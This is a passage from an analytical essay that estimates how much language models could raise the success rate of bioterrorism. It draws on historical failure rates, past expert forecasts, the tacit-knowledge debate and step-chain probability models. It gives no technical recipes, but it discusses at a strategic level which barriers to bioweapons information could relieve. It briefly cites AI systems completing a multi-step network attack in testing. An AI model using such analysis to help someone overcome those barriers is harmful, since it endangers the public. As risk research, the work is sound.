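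The estimate depends on how much weight old cases get. Suppose that 30 attempts all failed, 20 of them decades ago. Counting all 30 equally gives an upper bound of 10% on the success rate, and dropping the old ones raises it to 26%. Giving each old case half the weight of a recent one leaves the equivalent of 20 attempts and a bound of about 14%. No formula gives the right weight, which depends on how much equipment, policing and access to materials have changed since the old attempts. If those changes have made the work easier, old failures will make it look harder than it now is.

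The estimate depends most on whether crude poisonings are combined with attempts at mass killing. Among the three organised groups, only Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda sought mass deaths, and their two failures in two attempts leave an upper bound of 78% on the success rate. War interrupted al-Qaeda's work, and excluding that case raises the bound to 95%. Hardly anyone believes that groups of this kind succeed three-quarters of the time, but this doubt comes almost entirely from knowing how difficult the work is, rather than from counting cases.

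### Which way the records err

Gaps and mistakes in the lists bias the estimated failure rate in different directions. Secret state programmes probably make it look too high. A government may hide a working weapon or an expensive failure, but all four well-documented state programmes obtained something, so most undiscovered ones probably did too. This has little bearing on lone actors.

Plots that the police stop early are harder to classify. Suppose the police arrest four of ten plotters within a week, and one of the remaining six succeeds. The success rate is one in ten among everyone who started and one in six among those who weren't arrested. One in ten is the better estimate of danger to the public, provided that policing stays as effective. One in six is the better guide to how hard the technical work is, because counting arrests as technical failures exaggerates the difficulty when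 the arrested plotters were stopped before their work could succeed or fail.

Abandoned efforts have the opposite effect, because when a person quietly gives up, the failure goes unrecorded. There could be many such people. For ricin, a plant toxin, Righetti counts about eight public incidents in the United States this century, or roughly 0.3 a year, but some specialists told him that more than ten people a year actually have such intentions. In *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, Adalja likewise mentions almost monthly reports of people making ricin at home. State and local authorities in the United States have no general duty to report the ideologically motivated plots they foil, so some of these cases never reach a public database.

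If a list contains every success but only one in 30 failures, a recorded success rate of one in eight corresponds to a true rate of one in 211, or about 0.5%. This error is as serious as the uncertainty due to chance, but a statistical interval does not account for it. Righetti believes that databases record successes more fully than failures, so the acquisition rates in his counts are probably too high.

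Counting hoaxes as attempts raises the apparent failure rate and makes the estimate look more precise than it is. Including the 13 threats and hoaxes among Carus's confirmed terrorist cases lowers the top of the range from 34% to 19%, but nobody tried to make a biological weapon in those cases, so they aren't evidence of how difficult it is.

### When difficulty keeps people from trying

A count of attacks alone isn't enough to estimate how many attempts were made or what share succeeded. One attempt a year with a 1% chance of success produces one attack per century on average, and so do ten attempts a year with a 0.1% chance each.

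The number of attempts also depends on the chance of success. According to Righetti, the usual explanation for the absence of epidemic terrorism is that it is technically difficult and, partly for that reason, rarely attempted. Someone who expects a year of work for a 1% chance of success is less likely to begin than someone who expects three months of work for a 20% chance. Those who begin may soon turn to something easier. Righetti assumes that of the people who put in a month of effort, about a third would last three months and 8% would last a year.

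If difficulty deters people, the number of past attempts depended on how hard the work seemed at the time. A language model could raise that number by making the work easier, or only by making it look easier. Suppose that ten people a year try, each with a 2% chance of success, and that exaggerated claims about chatbots attract ten more, each with a 1% chance. The average success rate falls from 2% to 1.5%, but the expected number of successes rises by half. A trial that compared success rates with and without a model would miss this effect, because the experimenters decide how many people take part.

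The evidence for such deterrence is mostly indirect. Al-Qaeda's leaders at first doubted the plan for the 11 September 2001 attacks because of its scale and complexity, which suggests that terrorists take difficulty into account. But they went ahead, so difficulty does not always stop them. Many terrorists would also reject a contagious disease as a weapon for other reasons, such as the risk of killing their own supporters, and an easier method would not change their minds.

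Publicity alone may have less influence than people fear. Righetti cites research which found that COVID-19 did not seem to increase Islamic State's or al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons, even though it showed how much damage a virus can do. But lone actors may respond differently from groups, and the pandemic did not make a weapon look easier to build. Politics can also change the number of attempts. Jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 during the 2010s, so even a well-measured rate of attempts may not hold for a decade.

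### How earlier forecasts fared

With so few cases, analysts often turn to expert judgement. In late 2004 and early 2005 Richard Lugar, an American senator, sent a questionnaire to 132 security specialists and received 85 replies. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reports that respondents put the chance of a major biological terrorist attack with numerous deaths at an average of 19.7% over five years and 32.6% over ten. Some very high answers pulled up these averages, and the medians were only 10% and 20%.

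No such attack followed. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, reviewed the survey and judged the experts' predictions poor, which is fair for some of them. Four respondents put the ten-year risk of a biological attack at 97% or more, and about 40% of those who answered put it at 40% or more. Booker and colleagues calculated that an expert who thought an attack 75% likely in each five-year period should have seen only a 0.4% chance of four periods in a row without one.

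The verdict is too harsh on the group as a whole. A forecast of 19.7% leaves an 80% chance of no attack, so five quiet years were the most likely outcome. Even if the same forecast applied to each of four successive five-year periods, the chance of no attack in 20 years would be 42%, and at the median forecast of 10% it would be 66%. Booker and colleagues calculate that the average forecast gave three quiet five-year periods a probability of about 53%, and they compare using the forecast to flipping a coin. But 53% is the chance of no attack if the forecast was right, not a measure of how often the experts were right, so what happened was quite compatible with their forecast.

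The same review illustrates how little a few years without an attack should change an estimate. Booker and colleagues combined the experts' answers to the survey's nuclear questions with the fact that no attack had occurred. The average five-year risk fell from 16.4% to 12.8%, and the ten-year risk from 29.2% to 23.2%. They offer this only as an illustration, since the survey is a weak starting point. Lugar warned that it was not a scientific poll, but his warning is ignored in most of the later documents that cite it.

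Lugar's report also gives combined risks of 50% over five years and 70% over ten, but these cover an attack with any weapon of mass destruction, whether biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological. Booker and colleagues could not work out how he had derived them. Quoting the 50% as a failed forecast of bioterrorism makes the experts look more wrong than they were, because their average forecast was less than half that.

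The best-known warning came in 2008 from a commission set up by Congress, the Commission on the Prevention of Weapons of Mass Destruction Proliferation and Terrorism. Kellerhals (2008), in *Biological Terrorism Threat Is Increasing, Report Says*, quotes its conclusion that terrorists were "more likely than not" to use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. Adalja describes this as a prediction of an attack that would most likely be biological. No large-scale biological attack occurred in that period.

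The commission's wording makes its prediction hard to judge strictly. The prediction specified no number of deaths, so a poisoned letter might or might not count. It also applied only if the world failed to act "decisively and with great urgency", so its defenders can always say that governments did enough. But if the commission meant a mass-casualty attack, the prediction was wrong, and a forecaster who repeatedly issued similar warnings that didn't come true would deserve little trust.

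A single missed forecast is weaker evidence, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives events a 55% chance will see nothing happen 45% of the time. The absence of an attack favours a sceptic who had put the risk at 5% over the commission, but only by about two to one (95% against 45%). That is too little to change the mind of someone who already had strong reasons to side with either of them. The commission's warning and Lugar's survey also shouldn't be counted as two independent failures, since both came from American security circles in the years after 2001 and probably shared many assumptions.

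These misses are a good reason to distrust high probabilities attached to short deadlines, including new ones that mention AI, but they don't show that the risk is negligible. If the true chance of a major attack were 10% a year, 20 years would pass without one only 12% of the time, so 20 quiet years are fairly strong evidence against a rate that high. But 20 quiet years would occur 82% of the time if the annual chance were 1%, and 98% of the time if it were 0.1%. They therefore barely help distinguish those two rates, although one is ten times the other. Righetti, citing JASON, a group of scientists that advises the American government, similarly argues that checking such forecasts against history reveals little when an event is rare enough, because a forecaster who is badly wrong will usually have the same record as one who is right.

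## Why attempts failed, and which causes information can relieve

A failure rate does not show why the attempts failed. Ouagrham-Gormley, who has given the fullest account of the causes, argues that the main obstacle was a lack of practical expertise that no document contains. If she is right, few of the failed attempts would have succeeded with better information alone. Other analysts reply that words can convey much more of this expertise than she allows.

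### Why documents were not enough

Ouagrham-Gormley's interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists convinced her that biological weapons programmes failed because they lacked knowledge specific to weapons. In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she reasons that if programmes had the materials and still failed, something else must have stopped them. Analysts learned to judge weapons programmes by their access to materials because nobody can build a nuclear weapon without enriched uranium or plutonium. Biological work uses materials and equipment that also have ordinary civilian uses, so analysts who apply the nuclear test to it conclude that biological weapons must be easy to make.

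That knowledge is hard to acquire partly because the material is alive. She contrasts nuclear material, which has predictable physical properties, with organisms, which evolve and react to their surroundings and to handling, according to *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of her 2014 book with her response. Written instructions record what worked in one laboratory, so people elsewhere have to adapt them to their own equipment, conditions and abilities. Experience with one organism is also of limited use with another.

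Adapting instructions takes skill that people develop at the bench. They learn to tell by eye and touch whether work is going well. They may also not realise that a particular way they do something makes it succeed, in which case they won't mention it in a protocol.

The best evidence that written protocols can be insufficient comes from two Soviet weapons discussed in Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. One institute designed the weapons, and other facilities had to produce them. Staff at those facilities had extensive protocols and samples, but they could not make either weapon without the original scientists' help on site. A plant in Kazakhstan took five years to produce one of them. Visiting scientists filled the staff's knowledge gaps, but adapting the protocol to the new site required three additional years of experiments, and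 the result still differed from the original.

Leading civilian virologists at a new Soviet facility in the 1970s needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with experienced weapons scientists teaching them. Veterans of the American bioweapons program told Ouagrham-Gormley that it took them about two decades to feel they knew their agents well enough.

These cases are strong evidence that a good recipe is not enough, because the people who struggled were trained and had a state behind them. They are weaker evidence of how long a lone actor would need, because the Soviet plants had to produce a standardised military weapon in quantity, which is much harder than making a small amount of something harmful, and bureaucracy may account for some of the delay.

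People learn this kind of skill mainly by working for a long time alongside others who have it. A team that has worked together for years can also do things that no member could do or explain alone, and Ouagrham-Gormley argues that this shared knowledge tends to disappear when the team breaks up.

Anything that keeps colleagues apart or makes them afraid to speak therefore damages a programme. In her 2012 article, Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a programme with the right information and experts may still fail if it organises them badly, and that secrecy makes bad organisation more likely. Nolan's 2015 review of the book, *Exploiting the Challenges to Bioweapons Development*, describes these problems in the Soviet Union. Scientists had little contact with one another, even within their own laboratories, while the KGB, the security service, reported on their progress. Some falsified results,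 and others followed instructions that they knew would fail. Success rates improved in the few cases where the government let scientists communicate more freely.

Political pressure and secrecy also hurt other programmes. Iraq replaced competent scientists with party loyalists, and Aum Shinrikyo lost practical knowledge when it moved its work to avoid discovery. But these causes do not explain every case. The American programme suffered from repeated reorganisation and low priority. The director of South Africa's programme was free of political and military control, but he used that freedom for personal gain.

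The argument's final step is that development has many stages, each with its own experts, and one person cannot have all the necessary skills. Ouagrham-Gormley once asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could produce a particular weapon, and he said it would be easy. She then asked him to go through the stages in order. At each one he thought of something else the terrorists would have to know, and he finally conceded that it was not so simple. Former American weapons scientists reacted the same way.

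The exercise probably corrected an oversight, since experts easily forget what they once had to learn. But almost any task looks harder after someone lists everything it requires. The scientists' change of mind is good evidence that their first answers were careless, but much weaker evidence about the chance of success.

### Bodily skill, judgement and team knowledge

"Tacit knowledge" covers several abilities that a language model would affect differently. Bodily skill is the ability to perform a movement reliably, such as riding a bicycle. Nolan points out that nobody can teach bicycle riding with a manual. Judgement gained by experience is the ability to tell whether work is going well and what to do next. For example, biologists sometimes say that cells look happy but find it hard to explain what a happy cell looks like. Team knowledge consists of shared habits and knowing who can do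 what.

Theorists disagree about how much tacit knowledge anyone could write down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi held that explicit knowledge always depends on tacit understanding, because readers have to know how to apply what they read. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) summarises a scheme by the sociologist Harry Collins, who divided tacit knowledge into three kinds according to what keeps it unspoken. Relational tacit knowledge is unspoken only because of circumstances, as when nobody has thought to ask, and it can become explicit at any time. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, although a machine might reproduce it. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and Collins regards it as the hardest to make explicit. It is broader than a laboratory team's habits, but people acquire both by taking part.

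A language model could help most with relational knowledge, such as unpublished laboratory advice, which becomes ordinary information once someone writes it down. Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014), in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, call such knowledge weak. Stronger forms include skill that people gain through trial and error or from a master. A background paper for meetings on the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons, suggested that kits and online resources were letting less skilled people do work that once required significant training. Marris and colleagues criticise the paper for overlooking the stronger forms.

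Revill and Jefferson (2014), in *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime*, accept that information and communications technology has partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge, but argue that analysts who neglect the concept get a distorted picture of the threat. This is more plausible than the claim that the need for skill stops everyone or no one. However, it does not settle how much tacit knowledge has eroded, and any estimate of a language model's uplift depends on that.

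Vogel (2006), in *Bioweapons proliferation*, examined Soviet weapons development and the threat posed by scientists from a former bioweapons facility in Kazakhstan. She concluded that existing ideas of tacit knowledge were not enough to assess such threats, and that governments needed ways to measure how scientists' skills erode over time. If skills fade without practice, a retired weapons scientist may be less capable than his record suggests. A language model might remind him of facts he had forgotten, but he would still need practice to recover his manual skill.

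An American advisory board had to decide whether publishing the results of two virus experiments would help terrorists. According to a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, the board could not assess the tacit knowledge behind the experiments, although that knowledge was critical to whether a terrorist could repeat them. One experiment had taken ten years to prepare and four to carry out, and was reported in an eight-page article. The board at first opposed publication but changed its mind after further details emerged at a meeting of scientists who worked with such viruses.

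### The case that words can convey the skill

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that analysts should stop presuming that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge. They think this presumption leads AI developers to underestimate the danger of their models.

Brent and McKelvey define tacit knowledge as knowledge relevant to a technical project that people cannot easily articulate. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on their paper, points out that by this definition, knowledge is no longer tacit once someone puts it into words. Brent and McKelvey therefore break tacit knowledge down into separate capabilities and ask whether words could convey each one. On this view, much of what looks like a single barrier of unteachable skill is advice that someone could give, including advice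 on choosing between alternatives or finding out why something failed.

Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is Anders Breivik, a Norwegian ultranationalist. He had no real scientific training and relied heavily on online sources, yet he took a technically demanding project from the first idea to a working bomb. His notes, which are both a laboratory notebook and a manual for others, show that besides following instructions, he had to make choices that depended on his circumstances and repeatedly solve unexpected problems. Brent and McKelvey judge that this chemical work was easily more complex than the laboratory work of handling animal viruses. They also cite past efforts to document work with viruses in writing.

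Another Belfer Center publication, on AI and biology, also claims that language models can substitute for previously tacit knowledge that took people decades of experience to acquire. If that is right, a large share of past failures resulted from a lack of good advice, and the failure rate could drop quickly once good advice became easy to get.

Breivik is a counterexample to the claim that difficult technical work always requires a teacher. One success isn't enough to estimate how often such people succeed, though, because nobody knows how many equally determined amateurs gave up. His case also involved chemistry. Marris and colleagues discuss an analysis of Aum Shinrikyo which suggested that biological weapons require more hands-on knowledge than chemical ones. If so, his success provides little evidence about biology. But Marris and colleagues doubt this distinction, noting that Polanyi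 found tacit knowledge in all scientific research and that Collins extended the idea even to bread machines. A sceptic who agrees with them cannot dismiss the Breivik case merely because it involved chemistry.

Breivik's case is better evidence that determined amateurs are dangerous than that a language model would make them much more so. He succeeded with the internet and no model. If people like him can already teach themselves, the success rate without a model is higher than sceptics believe, so a model could raise it only by a smaller factor. The effect might be larger for people who lack his persistence and would otherwise give up.

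### How much practice can advice replace?

Ouagrham-Gormley answers this line of argument in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, though she names no opponents. She accepts that scientists can put some tacit knowledge into words when they work together. But she objects that analysts treat this kind of tacit knowledge as the only kind, as if skill were a collection of laboratory tips, and leave out unconscious personal skill and the knowledge that teams and organisations hold.

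She adds that AI-generated instructions can contain critical errors that a novice would not notice. Even correct instructions would not give a novice laboratory skill or the ability to adapt the steps to local conditions. Experts can make better use of the advice, but they too have to check it in the laboratory.

The objection about errors would weaken if models made fewer of them. Even with a perfect model, a novice would still need practice, but that doesn't show that they need a human teacher. Ouagrham-Gormley describes tacit knowledge as developed through first-hand experimentation, and the American programme started with no bioweapons experience. Practice can therefore replace a mentor, though it takes time and failed attempts. A good adviser, human or artificial, might reduce both by explaining what went wrong.

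Part of the dispute is only about how to define tacit knowledge. If it means knowledge that nobody can articulate, then anything someone has successfully described was not tacit. But a reader of the description may still be unable to do the task, just as a child who hears a physicist explain exactly how a bicycle stays upright will still fall off. It is more useful to ask how well people perform after they receive the advice, which only bench trials can measure directly. Even those trials are hard to design. Experts convened by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that the role of tacit knowledge in laboratory work was among the things that complicate rigorous evaluation of models.

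### Weaknesses in the historical evidence

The four reviewers in the 2016 roundtable broadly accepted Ouagrham-Gormley's conclusion that biological weapons are much harder to make than officials had claimed. One of them, the political scientist Jacques Hymans, called it a complete fantasy that a lone terrorist could produce a weapon of mass destruction in his basement. But he and others found problems that limit what her evidence can show.

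Hymans complained that the book never clearly defines success, so readers can't tell how reliably the obstacles prevent it. He also noted that armies want weapons with precise, predictable effects that spare their own troops, while someone who only wants to kill many people doesn't need such weapons. He argued that the accidental leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979, when the Soviet Union was still struggling to perfect the weapon, might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had blown towards the city. On this view, some of the recorded failures fell short of a military standard that terrorists would not set themselves.

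In her response, printed with the reviews by Eden and colleagues, Ouagrham-Gormley defined a working weapon as one that can cause mass casualties when delivered. Two of her five cases, the United States and the Soviet Union, met that standard, and she told the reviewers that bioweapons "are not unfeasible". The other three, Iraq, South Africa and Aum, did not meet it. She rejected the Sverdlovsk example because the leak was an accident involving an unfinished product, and an agent alone is not a weapon. Her definition is reasonable for a study of weapons programmes but too strict for an estimate of public danger, because an agent that harms people by accident could also harm them on purpose.

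Hymans and Alexander Montgomery, another political scientist, also asked how the Soviet programme achieved anything if its organisation was as bad as Ouagrham-Gormley described. Hymans suggested that the programme's size and fragmentation had protected its scientists from interference, whereas Iraq's scientists could not avoid it. Ouagrham-Gormley disagreed. She credited some facility directors and political figures with overcoming the system's defects, and argued that fragmentation kept their advances from spreading. Her answer may be correct, but it makes the theory difficult to test, because it attributes successes to good managers and failures to bad organisation, and an analyst can tell which prevailed only from the result.

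Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's framework has three factors inside a programme (the organisation of work, management style and social setting) and five outside it (the amount of foreign help, the ability to absorb it, political priority, economic conditions and location). Montgomery wanted a table comparing all the cases on all the factors, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that the factors interact in such complex ways that a table might oversimplify. With eight interacting factors and only five cases, we can list important causes of failure but can't work out what share of it each one caused.

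The cases are also better evidence about organisations than about individuals. A lone actor has no rival departments or political overseers, so many of the management failures cannot happen to him. He also has no colleagues to learn from. Ouagrham-Gormley's account gives good reason to expect him to lack skill, but almost no direct evidence of how often lone actors fail for that reason.

### Which causes information could relieve

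The grades below are judgements about how much perfect information could relieve each cause on its own, regardless of how common the cause was. "Disputed" means that either side in the argument over tacit knowledge would probably change the grade, or that the grade depends on the type of actor.

| Cause of failure | Could information relieve it? | Main evidence | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | Largely | Written sources can supply facts directly | No |
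| Poor planning | Largely | Weapons scientists noticed overlooked requirements once they considered each stage | Yes: some leaders ignored good advice |
| Diagnosing failed work | Partly | Experts can explain some problems in words, but someone has to test the explanation | Yes: Brent and McKelvey would probably grade it higher |
| Judging results | Partly | Experts can describe some signs but recognise others only through experience | Yes, for the same reason |
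| Equipment | Hardly | Instructions do not provide it | No, although its importance is disputed |
| Materials | Hardly | Instructions do not provide them | No, although their importance is disputed |
| Manual practice | Hardly | Soviet staff with full protocols still needed help in person | Yes: Breivik taught himself |
| Trust within a group | Hardly | Fear and political interference damaged the Soviet and Iraqi programmes | Yes, for lone actors |
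| Secrecy | Hardly | Hiding restricted contact and disrupted work | Yes, for lone actors |
| Motivation | Hardly | Some plotters turned to easier weapons | Yes: claims that the work is easy may attract people |

Information can supply missing facts, but few of the well-documented failures happened only because facts were missing. Aum had trained scientists, and the Soviet plants had the designers' own protocols. A novice would lack many more facts, though the internet already supplies some of them.

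Poor planning belongs in the top grade only when the planner doesn't know better. Soviet scientists who carried out orders they expected to fail did not need better advice, and neither did an Iraqi government that preferred loyalty to competence. A small group or lone actor is more likely not to know how many skills the project requires. Good advice might improve their plan, or it might show them how hard the project is and lead them to give up. The Soviet scientist realized the task was harder than he had thought when he saw a full list of requirements.

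Both sides offer some support for the middle grade. Solving unexpected problems was central to Breivik's success, and Brent and McKelvey think guidance on such work can be conveyed in words. Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that AI tools may help experts diagnose problems, but doubts that novices could evaluate the answers. If she is right, diagnosis deserves a higher grade for a lone expert than for a lone novice. Judging results is harder to help with from a distance, because the adviser depends on what the novice notices and thinks worth reporting.

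Ouagrham-Gormley believes that equipment and materials are rarely the main obstacle, but her cases are four states and a wealthy cult. For someone with little money and no premises, they may be the first obstacle. Difficulty getting equipment can also increase the skill needed. Export controls force covert programmes to combine equipment from different sources that may not work well together, which leads to further experiments and exposes gaps in the staff's knowledge. Philip Egert, one of the reviewers, adds that a terrorist group may not be able to count on several years of steady electricity.

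Manual practice is the most disputed item in the bottom grade. Breivik had no teacher, so formal training is not always necessary. But he learned through repeated attempts, and although better information would have changed how many he needed, he would still have needed some. If a bench trial found that novices with a model did physical work much better than novices without one, manual practice should move up to the middle grade.

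Information cannot solve the problems of trust and secrecy, but it can sometimes make them less important. In Iraq, the Soviet Union and Aum Shinrikyo, the threat of an inspection or police activity could lead a programme to pause work, move its equipment or destroy records and stocks. Better technical knowledge would not have removed that threat. But a person who consults a model instead of recruiting a specialist has one fewer accomplice who might betray him. If he also needed the specialist to do hands-on work, he would still have to trust someone.

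Motivation mostly affects whether people start and whether they continue. Egert argues that terrorist groups have little reason to spend years on a weapon that may not work when they can carry out a conventional attack within days. But Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, wrote that his group took an interest in biological weapons because its enemies kept saying they were simple to make. Aum's leader speculated that similar American claims were disinformation meant to lure terrorists into wasting their time.

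Several of these causes usually operated together, so removing one would often have changed little. Ouagrham-Gormley attributes Iraq's failure to violent political interference, inexpert staff, interruptions, secrecy and poor organisation. Perfect information would have helped only with the staff's lack of expertise, and it could not have replaced practice.

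## Calculating the most that better information could add

An analyst can calculate the most that perfect information could add by separating the obstacles it would remove from those it would leave in place. Let I be the chance that an attempt gets past every obstacle that information could relieve, and let N be the chance that, having done so, it also gets past all the others. The overall success rate, P, is then

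P = I × N

Perfect information would raise I to 1 and leave N unchanged, so the success rate would rise from I × N to N. The maximum uplift is the ratio of these two rates, 1/I. If one attempt in five already gets past the obstacles that information can remove, an adviser can multiply the success rate by at most five.

The success rate alone does not determine this ceiling, as three invented cases show.

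| Success rate (P) | Chance of passing the obstacles information can relieve (I) | Chance of then passing the rest (N) | Ceiling on relative uplift | Largest absolute uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 1.25% | 1.25 times | 0.25 points |
| 1% | 20% | 5% | 5 times | 4 points |
| 1% | 2% | 50% | 50 times | 49 points |

A record of one success in 100 attempts fits all three rows equally well. Someone who cites the 99 failures as proof that a language model can hardly matter is assuming something like the top row, while someone alarmed by them is assuming something like the bottom row. Transformer observes that the barriers to biological attacks are hard to identify, and that knowing whether AI is lowering them is harder still. In the formula, identifying the barriers means splitting P into I and N, and knowing whether AI lowers them means measuring how much a model raises I.

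A real model will provide less than perfect information. If it raises I from 20% to 30%, the success rate rises by half, whatever the value of N, but N still determines how many additional people succeed.

### Placing the obstacles on one side or the other

A lack of laboratory skill is the hardest obstacle to classify, because researchers disagree about whether information can relieve it. Suppose half of all attempts get past a lack of facts, a tenth of those get past a lack of skill, and a fifth of those get past everything else, so that 1% again succeed. If advice cannot replace practice, as Ouagrham-Gormley largely holds, information can relieve only the lack of facts, and the ceiling is 2. If words can convey the skill, as Brent and McKelvey hold, I is 5% and the ceiling is 20. The two sides could agree on every past case and still differ tenfold about how much a model could add. An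 analyst who can't settle the dispute should calculate the ceiling both ways.

Counting failures by their cause can also overstate how much better information would help, because people who get the information may still fail for other reasons. Suppose that of 100 people who try, 60 fail for lack of information, 39 fail for other reasons and one succeeds. Only one of the 40 people who got past the lack of information succeeded. If the other 60 had succeeded at the same rate, perfect information would have added 1.5 successes, which puts the ceiling at 2.5. A total of 61 would require all 60 to succeed once they had the information.

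The 60 might not have done equally well. People who need help with one obstacle may be worse at the rest, which would put the true limit below 1/I. The limit could also be higher, for example if people who lack knowledge tend to have more money. Righetti has to make an assumption about this when he supposes that AI coaching raises science graduates' success rate in the laboratory from 1% to 11%. He leaves their success rate outside the laboratory unchanged because he expects AI help there to roughly offset the lower ability of those who succeed in the laboratory only with coaching. If they instead did half as well outside the laboratory as the graduates who needed no coaching, the overall uplift would be six times instead of eleven.

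The ceiling also differs between actors. He estimates that science graduates who succeed in the laboratory have a 26% chance of succeeding outside it, and that biologists with doctorates have a 65% chance. (The 26% is from his detailed tables. His text gives 50% and his summary 33%.) If information could remove every difficulty in the laboratory and none outside it, the graduates' overall success rate would rise a hundredfold, from 0.26% to 26%, and the biologists' would rise fivefold, from 13% to 65%. These are extreme limits, since hardly anyone thinks information could replace all laboratory skill.

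*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) makes a similar calculation for computer crime. It estimates a "saturated" uplift, based on the annual losses expected if attackers had an AI system with top marks on every test the risk model uses as an indicator. This is a less reliable upper limit than 1/I, because a system can get full marks on a test and still give imperfect help.

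Low values of I raise the ceiling more than high values lower it, so averaging I before calculating the ceiling gives too low a result. If I is equally likely to be 2% or 20%, the ceiling is equally likely to be 50 or 5, and its average is 27.5. Averaging the two values of I first gives 11%, which implies a ceiling of only about nine. The procedure in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* avoids this mistake by representing each uncertain quantity as a range of values, drawing from the ranges many times and calculating the result for each draw.

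### Does a long chain of steps keep the odds low?

Many sceptics argue that help with a few steps can't matter much because building a weapon takes so many. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, calculates that seven steps with a 50% chance of working each would all succeed less than 1% of the time. She concludes that the overall odds will remain extremely low even if a language model helps with some steps.

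The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on how many steps the model helps with and how much it helps. The figures below show the effect of raising the chance of success at some of the seven steps from 50% to 90%.

| Steps raised to 90% | Overall success rate | Relative uplift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1 |
| One | 1.4% | 1.8 |
| Two | 2.5% | 3.2 |
| Three | 4.6% | 5.8 |
| Four | 8.2% | 10.5 |

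With help on four of the seven steps, nearly 92% of attempts still fail, so Olvera is right that failure remains the usual outcome. But the success rate is about ten times higher, even though the other three steps are exactly as hard as before. Steps the model doesn't help with lower the success rate by the same factor with or without the model, so a long chain of them doesn't limit the ratio between the two rates.

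Even if each person has a low chance of success, the chance that at least one person succeeds can be much higher. If ten people try independently, it is 7.5% at the original rate and 57.5% at the higher one. A specialist quoted in Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) accepts that there are many barriers to making a biological weapon, but asks how likely it is that nobody will succeed, given how many people now work on such things. The question is fair, but the relevant number is how many people try to cause harm, which is far smaller than the number who work in biology.

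Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) make a more careful version of the chain argument in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They argue that the hardest stage limits the success of the whole chain, so large gains at the stages that depend on information may not raise it much. This is true of the absolute success rate. If one step that better information cannot improve works 1% of the time, the whole attempt can succeed at most 1% of the time.

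The relative uplift can still be large or small. If attempts get past all the other steps 1% of the time, the overall rate is 0.01%, and perfect information about those steps could raise it a hundredfold. If attempts already get past them 80% of the time, perfect information could raise the overall rate by only a quarter. So uplift isn't necessarily small just because AI fails to remove one barrier. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues that specialised AI tools for biology do not overcome the barriers of skill and resources. Even if the same is true of chatbots, estimating their uplift requires knowing how often people fail at the steps where AI does help.

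The number of steps also depends partly on the author, who can divide the same work into five steps or 50. Smaller steps should each be more likely to succeed, but people who assign every step a middling chance such as 50% may not adjust it. Anterola and colleagues report on a test in which AI systems had to complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 never finished in ten tries, while its successor, Mythos Preview, finished in six of ten. A 50% chance at each step would have put the odds of finishing at about one in four billion. A system that finishes six times in ten must pass each step about 98% of the time on average. Computer systems can repeat a failed action far more easily than people can repeat laboratory work, so the result is weak evidence about biology, but it is a good reason not to infer difficulty from the number of steps.

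Small errors also compound. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that slightly underestimating each of many steps produces a very small total that looks reasonable, because no single figure seems extreme. If the true chance at each of seven steps is 60% instead of 50%, the overall rate is 2.8% instead of 0.8%. In one of the computer-crime models that Anterola and colleagues discuss, varying two steps within plausible ranges moves the overall success rate from about 5% to about 12%.

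Multiplication also gives too low a figure when a step can be completed in more than one way. Three independent routes that each work 20% of the time give a 49% chance that at least one works. Anterola and colleagues therefore combine alternative routes before they multiply the steps. A model could help without making any route easier. If someone knew of only one route and learned of the other two from a model, his chance of completing that step would rise from 20% to 49%.

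Listing alternatives can also make success look too likely. Three routes that depend on the same missing skill will usually fail together, so the chance that at least one works stays close to 20%. A person with limited money may also be unable to try more than one. How much other routes should raise an estimate depends on whether the same actor could use them.

### When steps are not independent

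Multiplying the chances of success at each step is valid only if each figure is the chance of passing that step for people who have passed all the earlier ones. Anterola and colleagues define their figures this way and set them separately for each type of actor, so the product is exact. Multiplying an average person's chance at each step usually gives too low a result, because people who pass the early steps tend to be more able than average. Righetti compares them to surgeons, since a surgeon who has succeeded at ten operations is more likely than average to succeed at the eleventh.

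Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called the careless use of such chains the multiple-stage fallacy. His example, reproduced in *the multiple stage fallacy*, is the forecaster Nate Silver's estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the 2016 Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave each a 50% chance, for an overall chance of 1.6%. After Trump had passed four of them, the same reasoning implied a 25% chance, but prediction markets put it at 74%. In the passage quoted by *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Yudkowsky suggests that Silver judged the later stages by what he believed at the outset, instead of imagining what he would believe after seeing Trump pass the earlier ones.

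For bioweapons, correcting this mistake raises the estimated rate of success without a model, but it can greatly reduce the estimated uplift. In one imaginary population, everyone has a 50% chance of passing each of seven steps. In another, half the people are skilled and pass each step 90% of the time, while the rest are unskilled and pass each step 10% of the time, so the average is again 50%. A model then raises everyone's chance of passing to 90% on four of the steps in both populations.

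| | Everyone equally able | Half skilled, half unskilled |
|---|---|---|
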